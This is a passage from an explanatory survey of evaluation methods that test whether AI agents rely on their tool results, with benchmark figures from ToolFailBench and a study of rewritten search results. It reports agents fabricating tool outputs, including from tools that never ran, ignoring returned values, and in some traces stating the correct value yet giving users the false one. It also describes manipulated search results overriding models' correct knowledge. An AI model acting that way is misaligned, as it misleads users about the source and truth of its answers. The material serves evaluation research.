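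In a separate, more convincing check, Peng and colleagues stopped both agents at their first call and compared the accuracy of their answers under different conditions. The CounterCredit agent's accuracy was 6.8 points higher with the real crop than when it answered at once, and 11.0 points higher than with a random crop. For the other agent, the differences were −1.1 and 1.7 points. The CounterCredit agent had therefore learned to make calls and use what they returned.

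The method currently works only for crops, where a random piece of the same image is an obvious control. Peng and colleagues note that tools which return text need a control of their own. Pagadala and colleagues' study offers one by giving search agents either an excerpt that settles the question or a neutral excerpt from the same document collection. The decisive excerpt raised accuracy over the neutral one by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, on only 25 and 26 questions. Part of Nemotron's trouble was that in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive excerpt already provided, it kept searching until its budget ran out and gave no answer.

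### Planting a result the model would not guess

All the tests so far compare scores or probabilities, but a planted result can give more direct evidence. If a tool returns a value that the model would not produce by itself, and that value appears in the answer, the answer came from the tool. Zhang and Li's swapped marker genes worked this way, and Soni built ToolFailBench around the idea.

The benchmark's 750 tasks with planted results and 250 controls are spread evenly across finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In the first of two steps, the model receives the question and the tools and can choose to make a call. If it does, the harness supplies the planted result and switches off further calls, and the model writes its answer. Separating the steps lets Soni distinguish a model that made no call from one that made a call but ignored the result.

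Each run with a planted result gets one of four labels. It is a skip if no valid call was executed, and an ignored result if the model made a call but didn't use the result. It is a fabrication if the model added details the tool had not returned, such as a filing date. Otherwise the model used the result properly. A fixed rule and two judge models vote on the label. The table shows six of the 19 models, and its last column is calculated from the other columns.

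| Model | Used properly | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Ignored, as a share of runs with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 14.7% |
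| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 38.3% |

The last column estimates how often a model that makes a valid call doesn't use the result. Apart from the two Llama models, which are old, the share ranges from 0.8% to 7.1%. So in a short task with one call and one clear value, most models usually use the result they look up. Skipping the tool call was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, and an evaluator can catch it by counting runs with no calls. Longer tasks give agents more chances to lose track of a result, and ToolFailBench doesn't cover them.

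Models ignored tool results far more often in finance than in cybersecurity, with median rates of 12.24% and 0.68% under the fixed rule (excluding the Llama models). Soni suggests that a remembered share price or market value competes with the one from the tool. Scoring may also contribute, since the rule checks for the returned value in the answer and can miss a faithful paraphrase, and the three raters agreed least in finance.

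Soni left two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the ranking because they had no cleanly executed calls on the tasks that needed one, though for mistral-7b the harness may have failed to read the calls. Some of the two models' answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible figures. Soni counts such answers as skips, because a fabrication, as Soni defines it, requires an executed call. The fabrication rates in the table therefore exclude the most blatant kind, where a model reports results from a tool that never ran.

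### Does a planted result reward obedience to a wrong tool?

One objection to ToolFailBench is that a careful agent should sometimes distrust a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats accepting a tool's output as a fault when that output is wrong. In its experiment, 14 models searched the web, but another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. Without tools, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading the altered results.

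When the false answer was plausible, the models adopted it 68.0% of the time on average. Yang and colleagues define the override rate as how often a model adopted the false answer on questions it could answer correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. This rate was 56.4%. For four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, it was between 33.3% and 40.0%.

Both studies tested GPT-5.4-Mini. It used the planted value properly on 79.1% of Soni's tasks, which counts as a success, and had an override rate of 66.0% in the other study, which counts as a failure. Both results could come from the same tendency to accept what the tool returns.

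The objection is right about ToolFailBench as a measure of good judgement, but planted results still show where an answer came from. When a model switches from Laika to Albert II, the search results determined its answer. Whether it should have believed them depends on whether the tool or the model is more reliable on that question. The model should defer to the tool on today's share price, but it has good reason to resist a result that contradicts a fact that can't have changed since 1957. The models partly made this distinction, adopting false answers more often for facts that change quickly, but the override rate was above one half even for facts that never change.

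An evaluator can largely avoid the conflict by planting values only where the model should not trust its memory, such as a customer's balance or the rules of an invented company. ToolFailBench's share prices fit this better than its questions about drugs or statutes, where a clash with memory may be a reason to doubt the returned value. Counting warnings separately also helps. An answer that gives the returned value and adds that it looks wrong would still pass Soni's rule, because it contains the value, and it is more useful to the reader than one that repeats the value without comment.

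Agents notice some false results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials, some with a faulty tool. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms. Yang and colleagues found traces in which an agent questioned a result and even stated the correct value, but still gave the user the false one. Prompts that told agents to verify results reduced this and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right.

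Prompting has limits, though. Liu and colleagues showed an image model a false report that a detector had found no trace of an object that was in plain view. The model's probability that the object was visible fell to 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a true report. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised that probability only to 0.46.

*DeepStress* includes a version of the test in which each search result has a 50% chance of being accurate. The accurate results all agree with one another, while the false ones usually don't. An agent that believes the first result will often be wrong, but one that searches several times can identify the answer that recurs. The test works best on questions the model can't answer from memory, because otherwise it can ignore the results and still be right.

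### What the tests cost and which errors they miss

| Test | Extra work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing with and without tools | At least one extra answer per question, without tool calls | Answers that came from the tool although the model also knew them; changes due to chance |
| Answers before and after each call | Two short requests per call | Calls that pay off later; changes that any result would have caused |
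| Random result as a control | Five scorings per call, with access to the model's probabilities | Calls that pay off later; useful checks of an answer that was already likely |
| Planted result | A simulated tool and a planted value for every task | Results that the agent read and rightly rejected; how much of an ordinary score depends on the tool |

Pairing is the easiest test to apply to an existing benchmark, because it needs no access to the inside of a run. The before-and-after test required more than 31,000 extra requests in the ToolGate study. Each reply was one token long, but the model had to process the whole run up to that point each time. The before-and-after test and the random control work best when the answer is one of a few options. For a free-text answer, the evaluator would have to score a reference answer word by word, and many commercial services don't provide the probabilities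 this requires.

A planted result adds almost nothing to the cost of a run. Most of the work comes beforehand, because the evaluator has to control the tool and should also check that the model never gives the planted value without it. Soni did not test what each model would have answered from memory, so when a model ignored a result, we can't be sure that memory was the reason. Yang and colleagues had models attempt each question three times without tools, which shows what they would have answered from memory. These attempts also separate questions on which a model abandoned an answer it knew from those on which it had no better source than the tool.
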